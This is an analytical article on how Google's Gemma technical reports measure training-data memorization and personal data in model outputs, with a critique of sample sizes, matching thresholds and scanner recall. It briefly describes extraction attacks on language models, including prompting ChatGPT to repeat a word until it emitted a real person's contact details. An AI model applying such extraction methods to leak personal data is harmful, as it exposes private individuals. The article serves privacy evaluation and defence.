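# Memorization and Personal Data in the Gemma 2 Technical Report, Compared with Gemma 1

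## How the reports measure repeated training text

Gemma is a family of open-weight language models from Google DeepMind, which means anyone can download the models' learned parameters and run or alter the models. Gemma 1 came out in February 2024 in two sizes, with roughly 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 followed later that year with 2, 9 and 27 billion. Google DeepMind trained them all on trillions of tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific or mathematical text. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word.

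Training teaches a language model to predict the next token. The model learns to predict some passages so well that it reproduces them word for word, which researchers call memorization. Much of the repeated text is dull, such as software licences or lists of numbers. But text from the web also contains people's names, addresses and telephone numbers, which a model can reveal to strangers. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues prompted OpenAI's ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly. The output eventually switched to other text, including a real person's email signature with contact details.

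Google DeepMind's Gemma Team measured memorization in both generations and reported the results in *Gemma* (2024) and *Gemma 2* (2024). In a footnote to the second report, the team calls its definition of memorization "very restricted". A model has memorized text if a suitable prompt can get it to produce "near-copies of some training examples". The team adds that this does not mean a model "contains" its training data in the sense that anyone could retrieve an arbitrary example without specialised software or algorithms. The definition also excludes a model's ability to state where a named person works in wording that occurs in no training document, even though that person might object to the disclosure.

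### The 50-token test

The procedure in both reports goes back to Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given the text that comes just before it in the training data, produced the passage exactly. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with the same digits, the number counts. Anil and colleagues used a test of this kind in 2023 for PaLM 2, an earlier Google language model, and the Gemma Team states that it followed their method for Gemma 1. It runs as follows:

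1. Draw a sample of documents from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens of each document as a prompt.
3. Let the model generate 50 more tokens.
4. Compare these with the 50 tokens that really come next in the document.
5. Count the matches and divide by the number of documents. The result is the memorization rate.

Sampling saves computing time. Carlini and colleagues estimated that one graphics processor would take more than 30 years to test a 6-billion-parameter model on its whole 800-gigabyte training set, so they tested about 50,000 sequences at a time. The Gemma 1 team sampled 10,000 documents from each corpus in the training data. For Gemma 2, the team describes a uniform sample of the entire dataset but doesn't give its size.

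The missing sample size matters because the rates are low. The Gemma 2 Technical Report puts the model's overall rate of exact repetition below 0.1%. In a sample of 10,000 documents, a rate of 0.1% would mean ten matches, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Readers cannot work out the corresponding range for Gemma 2 without the sample size.

A uniform sample also measures only how much of the training data the model repeats on average. It includes very few of the passages that occur hundreds of times in the data, which the model is most likely to reproduce. Carlini and colleagues therefore drew a second sample that gave heavily duplicated passages as much weight as rarer ones. On that sample, a 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt. On a uniform sample, the same model reproduced only 7%, even after a 950-token prompt.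 A low average for Gemma 2 is thus consistent with much higher rates for text that appears many times in its training data.

Longer prompts also draw out more memorized text. On the duplicate-weighted sample, the share that the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced rose from 33% to 65% as the prompt grew from 50 tokens to 450. Carlini and colleagues use the term "discoverability phenomenon" for the fact that some memorized text comes out only when the prompt is long enough. The Gemma tests used 50-token prompts, at the short end of the range Carlini and colleagues tried, and longer prompts would probably have raised the Gemma rates. Because the prompt is always the first 50 tokens of a document, the test examines only tokens 51 to 100 and would miss, for example, a telephone number at the foot of a long web page.

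The rule for choosing each of the 50 tokens also affects the count. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the rule picks one. Most earlier studies used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives the same output every time. The Gemma Team does not say which rule it used. Carlini and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps many candidate continuations and looks for the most probable sequence overall. With it, they found just under 2 percentage points more memorized text on average.

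A 50-token match between a model's output and its training data is unlikely to be a coincidence. In the data that Carlini and colleagues used, 50 tokens came to about 25 words, which is longer than a typical English sentence. Nasr and colleagues compared large training sets with news articles written after the sets were complete. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to 50 to be safe.

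Some long passages are predictable enough for a model to complete without having seen them in training. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave their prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, raise the same problem with tests that check only whether a model can recall a string. A model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having memorized any document that does so. The Gemma Team describes no control model, so its rates may include some predictable text and be slightly too high.

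The comparison can also undercount memorized text, because it checks only the document's own continuation and a model may instead produce a passage from elsewhere in the training data. For passages that occurred about 100 times, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched the true continuation, while 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training set. They used the narrower comparison for most of their work because searching the whole set takes a lot of computation.

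The same study found that memorization increases with model size and with duplication in the training data, so both matter when comparing models. On the duplicate-weighted sample, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of reproduced passages by 19 percentage points. For passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, removing exact duplicates before training lowered the share reproduced from 3.6% to 1.2%.

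The Gemma 1 team tested pretrained models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. These suit the method because they continue whatever text they receive. A chat model instead begins a reply, and Nasr and colleagues found that this change of format alone makes ordinary prompting with training text fail.

### Exact and approximate matching

Both reports use two criteria to compare the generated tokens with the true ones. Exact matching requires all 50 tokens to be the same. Approximate matching allows an edit distance of up to 10% of the text's length. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

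*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) makes the case for the looser criterion. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stops a model from completing any run of ten tokens that occurs repeatedly in its training data. The filter cut the number of test documents that a 6-billion-parameter model reproduced verbatim from more than 12,000 to four. But the model still produced close copies, with a spelling error, a different space or "&" in place of "and". When Ippolito and colleagues repeated the experiment of Carlini and colleagues and counted near-copies too, they found up to twice as many memorized passages.

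The Gemma Team cites Ippolito and colleagues beside its 10% threshold, but the number does not come from their paper. Ippolito and colleagues called a passage memorized if its BLEU score exceeded 0.75, a cut-off they chose by looking at examples. BLEU is a machine translation measure that counts the short word sequences two texts share. They also reported character-level edit distance but set no threshold on it. They credit the idea of counting outputs within a chosen edit distance to 2021 work by Lee and colleagues.

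The 10% threshold predates the Gemma reports. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023), a Google paper on a multilingual dataset, required "90% Levenshtein similarity", which is equivalent to a 10% edit distance, and described this as similar to the method of Ippolito and colleagues. Christopher Choquette-Choo and Katherine Lee co-authored both papers and are listed as contributors to the first Gemma report, so the threshold probably reached Gemma as a convention within Google. Neither Gemma report explains the choice of 10%.

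An invented passage shows what the two criteria do. Suppose a training document continues after its first 50 tokens like this:

> The village library will close for repairs on Monday and open again in spring. Readers who want to renew a loan should write to the front desk or call Anna Reed on 02079460158 on any weekday before noon.

The passage has exactly 50 tokens if each word, full stop and digit counts as one. Gemma's tokenizer does split numbers into single digits, but real tokenizers also break up some longer words. The passage is 203 characters long, including spaces.

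If a model outputs the passage unchanged, the output meets both criteria. If three words differ ("Friday" for "Monday", "summer" for "spring" and "lunch" for "noon"), it meets only the approximate criterion, because three edits in 50 tokens is 6%. If five more words change, so that the text concerns a "town museum" with "members", a "main" desk and calls on any "morning", there are eight edits in 50 tokens, or 16%. The output then meets neither criterion, although it still contains Anna Reed's name and telephone number in full.

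| Model's continuation | Edits in tokens | Edits in characters | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0% | 0% | yes | yes |
| Three words changed | 6% | about 6% | no | yes |
| Eight words changed | 16% | about 20% | no | no |
| Eight digits of the number changed | 16% | about 4% | no | depends on the unit |

The Gemma Team does not state whether it measured edit distance in tokens or characters, so the same output could count as memorized or not. In the last row of the table, if the eight changed tokens are digits of the telephone number, the distance is 16% in tokens but about 4% in characters. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a real output whose distance from the true text is 13.6% in characters and 16% in tokens.

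Neither criterion measures what matters most for privacy, since the version with the wrong telephone number may count as a near-copy while the version with the right one does not. Approximate matching permits only five changed tokens in 50, which leaves little room for the paraphrase the team says it is meant to capture. It is best understood as an allowance for small errors. Ippolito and colleagues got models to reproduce famous texts entirely in capitals by writing the prompt in capitals, and such a copy would count as almost entirely new under a character count that distinguishes upper from lower case.

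### Discoverable and extractable memorization

The 50-token test requires a copy of the training data, because the prompts come from it. The test finds what Nasr and colleagues call discoverable memorization, in which the model is given a prefix from the training data and produces the passage that follows it there. They contrast this with extractable memorization, in which someone without access to the training data can devise a prompt that makes the model produce training text. Attackers normally lack that access, and so do outside auditors of Gemma. Google has not published the training data, so nobody else can repeat its test.

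*Gemma* justifies measuring discoverable memorization by calling it a "reasonable upper-bound" on a model's memorization, and cites Nasr and colleagues. The reasoning is that the true opening of a passage should be the best prompt for the rest, so an attacker who has to guess will recover less. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that covers the same research, more cautiously treats discoverable memorization as a loose upper bound on the total and the yield of extraction attacks as a loose lower bound.

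Nasr and colleagues could check this using 16,647 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text. Earlier work had established whether GPT-Neo, a 6-billion-parameter model, would complete each passage when given its true opening. They then attacked the model using random five-token snippets from Wikipedia as prompts, rather than text taken from its training data. They generated several hundred billion tokens of output and searched it for the passages.

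| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| **Extracted by the attack** | 1,799 | 618 |
| **Not extracted** | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Prompting with the true openings found 5,010 memorized passages in total, about twice the 2,417 that the attack found. The Gemma Team's claim therefore holds here for the totals, but not for every passage. The attack recovered 618 passages that prompting with the true openings had missed, about a quarter of the attack's total. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding caused these misses, because if the most probable token is wrong at a single point, the output can leave the true text and never return to it. They still judged discoverable memorization a "reasonably tight" guide to what an attacker can extract.

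That comparison also depends on how hard the attacker tries. The number of different memorized passages was still growing after hundreds of billions of tokens, so a longer attack would have closed some of the gap. An attacker who has part of a document can use a prompt longer than 50 tokens. Sampling repeatedly from the same prompt can also extract more than one greedy attempt. For one model and a set of company emails, Hayes and colleagues found a greedy rate of 1.3% and a maximum of 9.04% under repeated random sampling. The Gemma rates are therefore a reasonable estimate of what one standard prompt per document extracts, but calling them an "upper bound" is too strong.

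## Comparing Gemma 2 with Gemma 1 and other models

*Gemma* reports that Gemma 1 memorized its training data at about the same rate as PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. The Gemma Team's first comparison had shown much lower rates for Gemma 1 than for the PaLM models. It used the method Google had earlier used to compare PaLM 2 with PaLM, which tests the models on the part of their training data that they share. Gemma 1's training data overlapped with PaLM's even less than PaLM 2's had, and the team attributed the low rates to this small overlap.

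The Gemma 1 report then estimated the model's "total memorization" over its whole training set, a measure it describes as more reliable. By that estimate, Gemma 1 no longer had an advantage over PaLM. Its memorization rate was therefore typical of Google's models at the time, which makes it an ordinary baseline for Gemma 2.

Gemma 1's memorization rate was about 50% higher when approximate matches were counted along with exact ones. The increase was nearly the same for every type of source.

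### Lower rates in Gemma 2

*Gemma 2* reports memorization rates below 0.1%, significantly lower than those of earlier models of similar size. Like Gemma 1, Gemma 2 memorized more from code, wiki and science sources than from others, but it memorized less than Gemma 1 "across the board". The paper charts the individual rates on a logarithmic scale, so two bars of similar height can represent rates that differ several-fold.

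Gemma 2's approximate memorization rate was much lower than even Gemma 1's exact rate. Since Gemma 1's approximate rate was about 1.5 times its exact rate, Gemma 2's approximate rate must have been less than two-thirds of Gemma 1's. The Gemma 2 report refers here only to "this model", without specifying which of the three sizes. This makes the result harder to explain, because Google DeepMind did not train the three sizes the same way.

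For some sources, approximate matching found nothing that exact matching had missed. Some of these results could be due to chance if the number of matches was small. Suppose a sample of 10,000 documents from one source contains four exact matches. If Gemma 2 behaved like Gemma 1, approximate matching would add two more on average, but it would add none about one time in seven. Gemma 2 may therefore be no less likely than Gemma 1 to produce near-copies of text from these sources.

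Repetition in the training data is a likely reason for the higher rates on code, wiki and science text. Carlini and colleagues found that models memorize repeated passages much more often than rare ones. *VaultGemma* (2025), a Google paper about a later model trained on the same dataset as Gemma 2 27B, reports that the developers weighted each source by quality and drew documents in proportion to the weights. A document could enter the mixture up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. The paper does not list the weights, but encyclopedia and science articles plausibly had high ones. Code also contains many copied files and licence texts.

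### How the data mix affects the total

Because the rates differ so much between sources, a model's total rate depends on how much of each source is in the test sample. Suppose that a model reproduces 1% of code passages and 0.02% of web passages. If 5% of the sample is code, the total is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.02% = 0.069%.

In this example, code makes up only 5% of the sample but almost three-quarters of the memorized passages. The table shows how the total changes when the mix of sources changes but the model's memorization rate for each source stays the same.

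| Code in the sample | Web text in the sample | Total memorization rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.020% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.069% |
| 15% | 85% | 0.167% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.510% |

The last row shows the rate a tester would get by taking equal numbers of documents from the two sources and averaging the results. This matters in practice because the Gemma reports describe their samples differently. The Gemma 1 team sampled each source separately, the Gemma 2 team sampled the whole dataset uniformly, and the Gemma 3 team drew a sample "distributed uniformly across different corpora", which could mean equal numbers from each source. In the invented example, switching from a proportional sample to an equal one would raise the rate more than sevenfold.

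Models trained on different data are also tested on different passages, each drawn from the model's own training set, and one set may contain more repeated or predictable text than another. Testing all the models on the same passages would not solve this problem, as the comparison with PaLM showed, because results on a passage that only one model was trained on mainly show which model that was.

The breakdown by source is therefore better evidence of an improvement than the total. Training on less code would have lowered Gemma 2's total without changing its rate for code, but the rates fell for every type of source, which a change in their proportions cannot explain. The contents of each category may still have changed. For example, the code in Gemma 2's training data may include fewer duplicate files than the code in Gemma 1's, and neither report gives enough detail to check.

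### Possible causes of the fall

Filtering alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the team used the same filtering techniques for both generations to remove certain personal information and reduce the risk of "recitation", its term for repeating training text. Neither report mentions removing duplicates from the pretraining data, a step known to reduce memorization.

The models also differed in size, in the amount of training text and in what they learned to predict:

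| Model | Training tokens | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B | 3 trillion | actual next token |
| Gemma 1 7B | 6 trillion | actual next token |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 trillion | teacher's probabilities |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 trillion | teacher's probabilities |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13 trillion | actual next token |

Gemma 2 2B trained on a third less text than Gemma 1 2B, which might have reduced memorization, but the 9B model trained on a third more than Gemma 1 7B. Larger models also tend to memorize more, so the size of the 9B and 27B models should have raised their memorization rates.

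Training on more text can lower the measured memorization rate, because the rate is a share of the whole. If a model can memorize only a limited amount, adding new documents increases the total faster than the memorized part. A lower rate therefore does not necessarily mean that an attacker could extract less text. As a hypothetical example, a model that memorized 0.1% of 6 trillion tokens would have memorized 6 billion, while one that memorized 0.05% of 13 trillion would have memorized 6.5 billion.

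The effects of changes to the architecture are harder to assess. Gemma 2 has more layers than Gemma 1, and half of them attend to only the last 4,096 tokens. The memorization test uses 100 tokens in all, so this limit cannot have cut off any of the prompt, but it may have affected what the model learned in training.

### Memorization under distillation

Researchers have studied distillation more directly. In ordinary training, the model learns to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next in the document. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to all the possible next tokens. For the 2B and 9B models, Google DeepMind minimized the quantity

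−Σ P_T(x | c) log P_S(x | c),

where c is the preceding text, x runs over the possible next tokens, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The quantity is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Distillation could reduce memorization or pass it on from teacher to student. Suppose the next token is the digit 4 in somebody's telephone number. Ordinary training pushes the model towards giving 4 a probability of 100%. In distillation, a teacher that has not memorized the number gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%, and the student learns to do the same. But if the teacher has memorized the number, it gives 4 a high probability, and the student may learn the number from it.

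Distillation mostly reduced memorization in experiments with small models. In *From Teacher to Student*, Singh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on 10,000 pairs of instructions and responses, then distilled it into three smaller versions. With ordinary training, the 120-million-parameter model reproduced 33% of the training responses word for word. Training it to match the teacher's probabilities reduced this to 10%. The reduction was much smaller for the 760-million-parameter model, from 52% to 47%. These rates are far higher than Gemma's because Singh studied fine-tuning, in which a model trains further on a small, specialised dataset.

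*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used the same kind of 50-token test as the Gemma reports. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained a teacher model on a million web passages, then trained two copies of a smaller model on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and one by distillation. They repeated the experiment with three families of open models, Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3. The last row of the table shows a smaller experiment on pretraining.

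| Experiment | Teacher | Small model, ordinary training | Small model, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, fine-tuning | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| OLMo-2, fine-tuning | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuning | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |
| Pythia, pretraining | 1.57% | 0.27% | 0.06% |

The distilled model, or student, memorized less in every case. Students also memorized few of the passages that only their teachers had memorized. In the main Pythia experiment, the teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model had not, and the student reproduced 18 of them. The teacher and the ordinary small model had both memorized nearly all the passages that the student memorized. These easily memorized passages tended to be repetitive text that compresses well.

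Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited capacity of small models. On a difficult passage, ordinary training forces such a model to give the true text a high probability even though it remains uncertain about what comes next, which they call "forced memorization". Distillation lets the student model spread its probability over several tokens when it cannot match the teacher's confidence.

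The pretraining experiment is the closest to Gemma's situation. The researchers took a partly trained Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and distilled it for five passes over about a million passages. The ordinary model saw those passages only once in the same stretch of training, yet it memorized more than four times as many of them as the distilled model. But the experiment covered only a short stretch of pretraining, and Google DeepMind used distillation for trillions of tokens.

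Borkar and colleagues also used a "temperature" of 2, a setting that evens out the teacher's and student's probabilities before comparing them, and found that higher temperatures reduced memorization. The formula in *Gemma 2* has no temperature setting, so distillation may have reduced Gemma's memorization by less.

However, a 2025 machine translation study by Dankers and Raunak, which Borkar and colleagues discuss, found that students usually inherited their teachers' memorization. Those students were trained on text the teacher generated, not on its probabilities. When Borkar and colleagues tried this method, the total memorization rate stayed at 0.07%, but the student inherited 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorized, compared with 18 when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities. Gemma 2's pretraining used the teacher's probabilities, so the more favourable results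 are more relevant to it.

Distillation probably lowered the memorization rates of the 2B and 9B models, but Google DeepMind trained the 27B model from scratch, without distillation. If the 27B model's rate also fell, as the report's general statement about Gemma 2 suggests, something else must have contributed.

The Gemma Team trained two 2B models on 500 billion tokens each, one from scratch and one by distillation from a 7B model. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, and the other averaged 60.3. The team reports no memorization test of these two models, though it could have used them to measure the effect of distillation on memorization while holding model size and the amount of training text constant.

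*VaultGemma*, a later Google paper, attributes the decline in memorization over successive Gemma generations to "changes in the training architecture and recipe". "Recipe" could cover distillation, the data mix, the length of training and much else, and the paper includes no experiment that separates their effects. It therefore remains uncertain what caused Gemma 2's improvement and whether a developer who copied one part of the method would get the same benefit.

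### Gemma 3 and Gemini

The decline continued with Gemma 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2025 in sizes of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Gemma Team found much lower memorization rates than for any earlier model it compared. The three larger models had nearly the same rate, and the 1B model had a lower one. Model size had a weaker effect here than Carlini and colleagues had found, even though the 27B model was trained on 14 trillion tokens and the 4B model on only 4 trillion.

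Google DeepMind trained all four sizes of Gemma 3 by distillation. The 27B models of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 were trained on similar amounts of text, but only the Gemma 3 model was distilled. Gemma 3's lower memorization rate is consistent with the view that distillation reduces memorization, but other changes could also have lowered the rate. The team changed the architecture, added images and more multilingual text, and reduced the share of low-quality data. It also switched to a new tokenizer, so 50 tokens may no longer cover the same amount of text.

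Google also tested its closed Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, using more than 700,000 training documents, and again found much lower memorization rates than for earlier models.

Near-copies have become far more common relative to exact copies. Gemma 1's rate of approximate memorization was about 1.5 times its rate of exact memorization. Google reports a ratio of 14 for Gemini 1.5, and the Gemma Team reports roughly 24 for Gemma 3. The ratio can rise while both rates fall, if the exact rate falls faster. An increase from 1.5 to 24 is 16-fold. If the exact rate fell by a factor of 80, for example, the approximate rate would have fallen by a factor of five.

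The exact rate is likely to fall faster because a single wrong token prevents an exact match. Suppose a model has partly memorized a passage, and each of the next 50 tokens has the same, independent chance of being wrong. If edit distance counts tokens, a continuation with up to five errors is still an approximate match.

| Chance of error per token | Exact match | Approximate match | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
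| 1% | 61% | nearly 100% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 96% | 12.5 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 62% | 120 |

As the model's recall gets worse, exact matches almost disappear while most near-copies remain. Real errors are not independent, because one wrong token can change the rest of the output, but the same tendency should hold.

Gemma 2 does not fit this pattern. For some sources its ratio was 1, lower than Gemma 1's, while Gemma 3's average was about 24. Chance in a small sample might hide a 50% increase, but it is unlikely to hide one this large. Either Gemma 3 makes different kinds of errors, or the team changed how it sampled the passages or measured edit distance. The reports do not explain the jump, so comparisons of the approximate rates across the series are less reliable than comparisons of the exact ones.

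Google describes approximate memorization as less severe than exact memorization. That is reasonable for a copied article or program, where each error makes the copy less faithful, but it is less reassuring for personal data, as the Anna Reed example showed.

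## Checking the repeated text for personal data

The Gemma Team ran a second test on the outputs it had counted as memorized, because the memorization rate does not measure how much of the repeated text is personal data. It scanned them with Sensitive Data Protection, a Google Cloud service that searches text for personal data, and counted the outputs that the service flagged. Google used to call the service Cloud Data Loss Prevention, and many researchers still call it Google DLP.

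### How the scanner detects and grades personal data

The service has a separate detector for each type of information, such as names, telephone numbers or US Social Security numbers. According to Google Cloud's *InfoTypes and infoType detectors*, the methods include pattern matching, checksums, machine learning and analysis of the surrounding words. For a credit card number, the service checks the length, the opening digits, the context and the checksum (a calculation on the digits that catches most typing errors).

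The service gives each match one of five likelihood grades. It grades "SSN 222-22-2222" as very likely to be a Social Security number because the number has the right format and follows the abbreviation "SSN". It grades "999-99-9999" as very unlikely because real Social Security numbers never start with 9 and no nearby word suggests that it is one.

Users choose which detectors to run and the lowest likelihood to report. Google Cloud's *Match likelihood* gives the example of a document that contains ten street addresses. The scanner flags five passages, four of which are addresses. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that are correct, is 4/5. Its recall, the share of real addresses that it finds, is 4/10. Raising the likelihood cut-off generally improves precision but lowers recall, and the default, "possible", is a compromise between the two. The Gemma reports give neither the cut-off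 nor the list of detectors.

Severity is a separate grade for how sensitive the information is. Google Cloud's guidance on rating whole tables and file stores lists credit card numbers and certain national identifiers as examples of high sensitivity, and email addresses and telephone numbers as examples of moderate sensitivity. The service also has a default sensitivity for each type of information, and the three severity levels in the Gemma reports probably come from these defaults. If so, a model could reveal Anna Reed's telephone number from the earlier example without affecting the high-severity result.

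### What the scans found

None of the models produced any high-severity data in Google's tests.

| Model | Highest severity | Two lower severities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | none | some, shown only in a chart |
| Gemma 2 | none | 0.00026% "of memorized data" |
| Gemma 3 | none | none |
| Gemini 2.5 | none | none |

*Gemma* labelled the highest level "sensitive" and the other two "personal". *Gemma 3 Technical Report* counted a flag at any level as personal information and found none. It concluded that the rate was "below our detection thresholds", but did not give a value for these thresholds. Part of the fall to zero may follow from the lower memorization rates, which leave less text for the scanner to flag.

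The zero for Gemma 3 is surprising, because the team describes the scanner's rules as broad and prone to false positives. Google's general location detector flags any place name, such as Paris, and its date detector flags the word "today". Software licences, a common kind of memorized text, often name a copyright holder. If the team had run all the detectors on a few hundred memorized outputs, it should have found some false positives. It probably ran fewer detectors, used a high cut-off or had few outputs to scan, and any of these would make the zero less informative.

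### The denominator of the Gemma 2 figure

The rate of 0.00026% in *Gemma 2* is equivalent to about one in 385,000:

1 ÷ 0.0000026 ≈ 385,000.

The phrase "of memorized data" suggests that the team divided the number of flagged outputs by the number of memorized outputs. If so, it had at least 385,000 memorized outputs, because one flagged output among fewer would give a rate higher than the one reported. Fewer than 0.1% of samples were memorized, so the team would have needed more than 385 million samples. Counting near-copies as memorized would lower this number, but it would still exceed 250 million if near-copies increased the memorized total by half, as they did for Gemma 1. By comparison, Google used only about 700,000 documents to test Gemini 2.0 and 2.5.

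The team may instead have divided by the number of all the samples it tested, memorized or not. One hit in about 385,000 samples would then give the published figure.

| | If the rate is a share of memorized outputs | If the rate is a share of all samples |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed for one hit | more than 385 million | about 385,000 |
| Memorized outputs among them | about 385,000 | fewer than 385 |
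| Share of memorized outputs flagged | 0.00026% | more than 0.26% |

The wording suggests that the figure is a share of memorized outputs, but the sample size needed suggests a share of all samples. The Gemma 1 report, whose evaluations the team reused for Gemma 2, also supports the second reading. Its chart shows "memorization rates" for personal data, which the team describes as often much lower, apparently meaning lower than the overall memorization rate. That comparison makes most sense if both are shares of all samples.

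This calculation uses only the published figures, and the report does not make clear which denominator is right. The choice of denominator changes the share of memorized outputs that contain flagged data by a factor of more than a thousand. The report also omits the number of hits. If there was only one hit, the published rate could be five times too low by chance alone.

### What a count of zero can establish

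A scan that finds nothing shows that personal data is probably rare in a model's memorized outputs, but how rare depends on the number of outputs scanned. If a share *p* of all memorized outputs contains personal data, the chance of finding none in *n* independent outputs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. If the true share were any higher, the scan would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time. For small *p*, the expression is close to e^(−*pn*), which equals 0.05 when *pn* is about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

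The bound is 3% with no hits in 100 memorized outputs and 0.03% with no hits in 10,000. If a model had memorized 10 million documents, or 0.1% of a training set of 10 billion, as many as 300,000 of them could still contain personal data after a clean scan of 100 memorized outputs, and as many as 3,000 after a clean scan of 10,000.

The Gemma Team does not report *n* for any of its models. For Gemini, Google reports testing 700,000 documents. As a rough illustration, if 0.1% of them were memorized, Google would have had 700 outputs to scan, and finding no personal data would put the upper bound at about 0.4%.

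### False positives and misses

The Gemma Team argues in all three reports that its results probably overestimate the amount of personal data, because the scanner ignores context and so flags harmless text. In *Gemma*, the team writes that such tools "only match patterns and do not consider the context". Taken literally, this conflicts with Google's documentation, which lists context analysis among the scanner's methods.

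But the detectors use nearby words to recognise a type of information, not to judge whether it is private. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found that the address and telephone detectors in four widely used scanners, including Google's, did not distinguish a person's home details from an employer's. Some of the flagged text in the Gemma tests was therefore probably harmless.

Relying on nearby words can also cause a scanner to miss personal data. Google Cloud warns that many detectors report a match only when they find contextual clues. In the 50-token test, the prompt might end with "My phone number is" and the continuation begin with the digits. If the team scanned only the continuation, the scanner might have missed the number because the words identifying it were in the prompt.

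The argument about false positives applies to the lower-severity figures for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, but not to the most reassuring results, which are counts of zero. When the scanner flags nothing, the only possible error is that it missed personal data.

Outside researchers have found that Google's scanner can miss whole types of sensitive information. Larson and Leach tested it and three other scanners on scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Google's scanner found the Social Security numbers in 93% of the documents that contained them. But the researchers had recorded eleven types of sensitive information, including marital status, health and religion, and seven of those types went undetected by all four scanners.

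In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) labelled 2,061 table columns by hand and compared the labels with the scanner's results at the "likely" cut-off. *Privacy-Preserving Redaction of Diagnosis Data through Source Code Analysis* (2024) reports tests on the logs of three business applications. Both studies give precision and recall, so they can be used to check the claim that the scanner overestimates. Dividing precision by recall gives the number of real items per flagged item.

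| Material | Precision | Recall | Real items per item flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table columns | 53% | 63% | 0.8 |
| Logs, telecoms customers | 85% | 48% | 1.8 |
| Logs, fraud detection | 98% | 22% | 4.4 |
| Logs, customer segmentation | 92% | 10% | 9.1 |

The scanner overcounted only for the table columns. In the customer segmentation logs, there were about nine real items for each one it flagged.

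These results do not apply directly to Gemma, since tables and logs differ from web text and the scanner's settings may have been different. The tables were also anonymized, which could have lowered the recall, because Google Cloud warns that fake data may fail the scanner's checks. Still, the results give little support to the claim in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* that the scanner is designed for high recall. Google Cloud recommends a cut-off below the default for users who need higher recall.

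A count of zero is also weaker evidence when the scanner has low recall. If the scanner finds only a share *r* of the outputs that contain personal data, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*rn*). After a clean scan of 100 outputs, the bound would rise from 3% to 4.8% with a recall of 63%, and to about 30% with a recall of 10%.

Accuracy also varies with the type of information. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio, Microsoft's open-source scanner, found every email address without a false alarm, but its precision and recall for locations were between 52% and 62%. It found every date, but only 13% of the passages it flagged as dates were correct.

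Presidio did much worse in *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, where it found 7% of the most sensitive items and 2% of partial mentions. Partial mentions matter for the Gemma test because a 50-token continuation can begin or end in the middle of an address. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 74% of the most sensitive items in the same benchmark, so a language model might make a better scanner. Gemma 2 9B itself outperformed Google's scanner in Telkamp and Hulsebos's table test, with a precision of 74% and a recall of 82%.

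If the automated filters used on the training data detect the same formats as the scanner, they will have removed much of the personal data the scanner could find and left what it would miss. A clean scan would then show that the filters had worked on those formats, but not that the model had memorized no other personal data.

The scanner checks only continuations that meet at least one of the two matching criteria, so it misses personal data in any others, such as the correct telephone number in the earlier example of Anna Reed. It also misses passages that the team did not sample. If a model had memorized home addresses from 1,000 documents in a training set of 10 billion, a uniform sample of 385,000 documents would have only about a 4% chance of including any of those 1,000.

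## Judging the privacy risk of releasing the weights

If a model has memorized somebody's home address, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can block the address in the output, limit how often each customer queries the model, or switch the model off. Once the developer publishes the weights, it has none of these controls over the copies people download.

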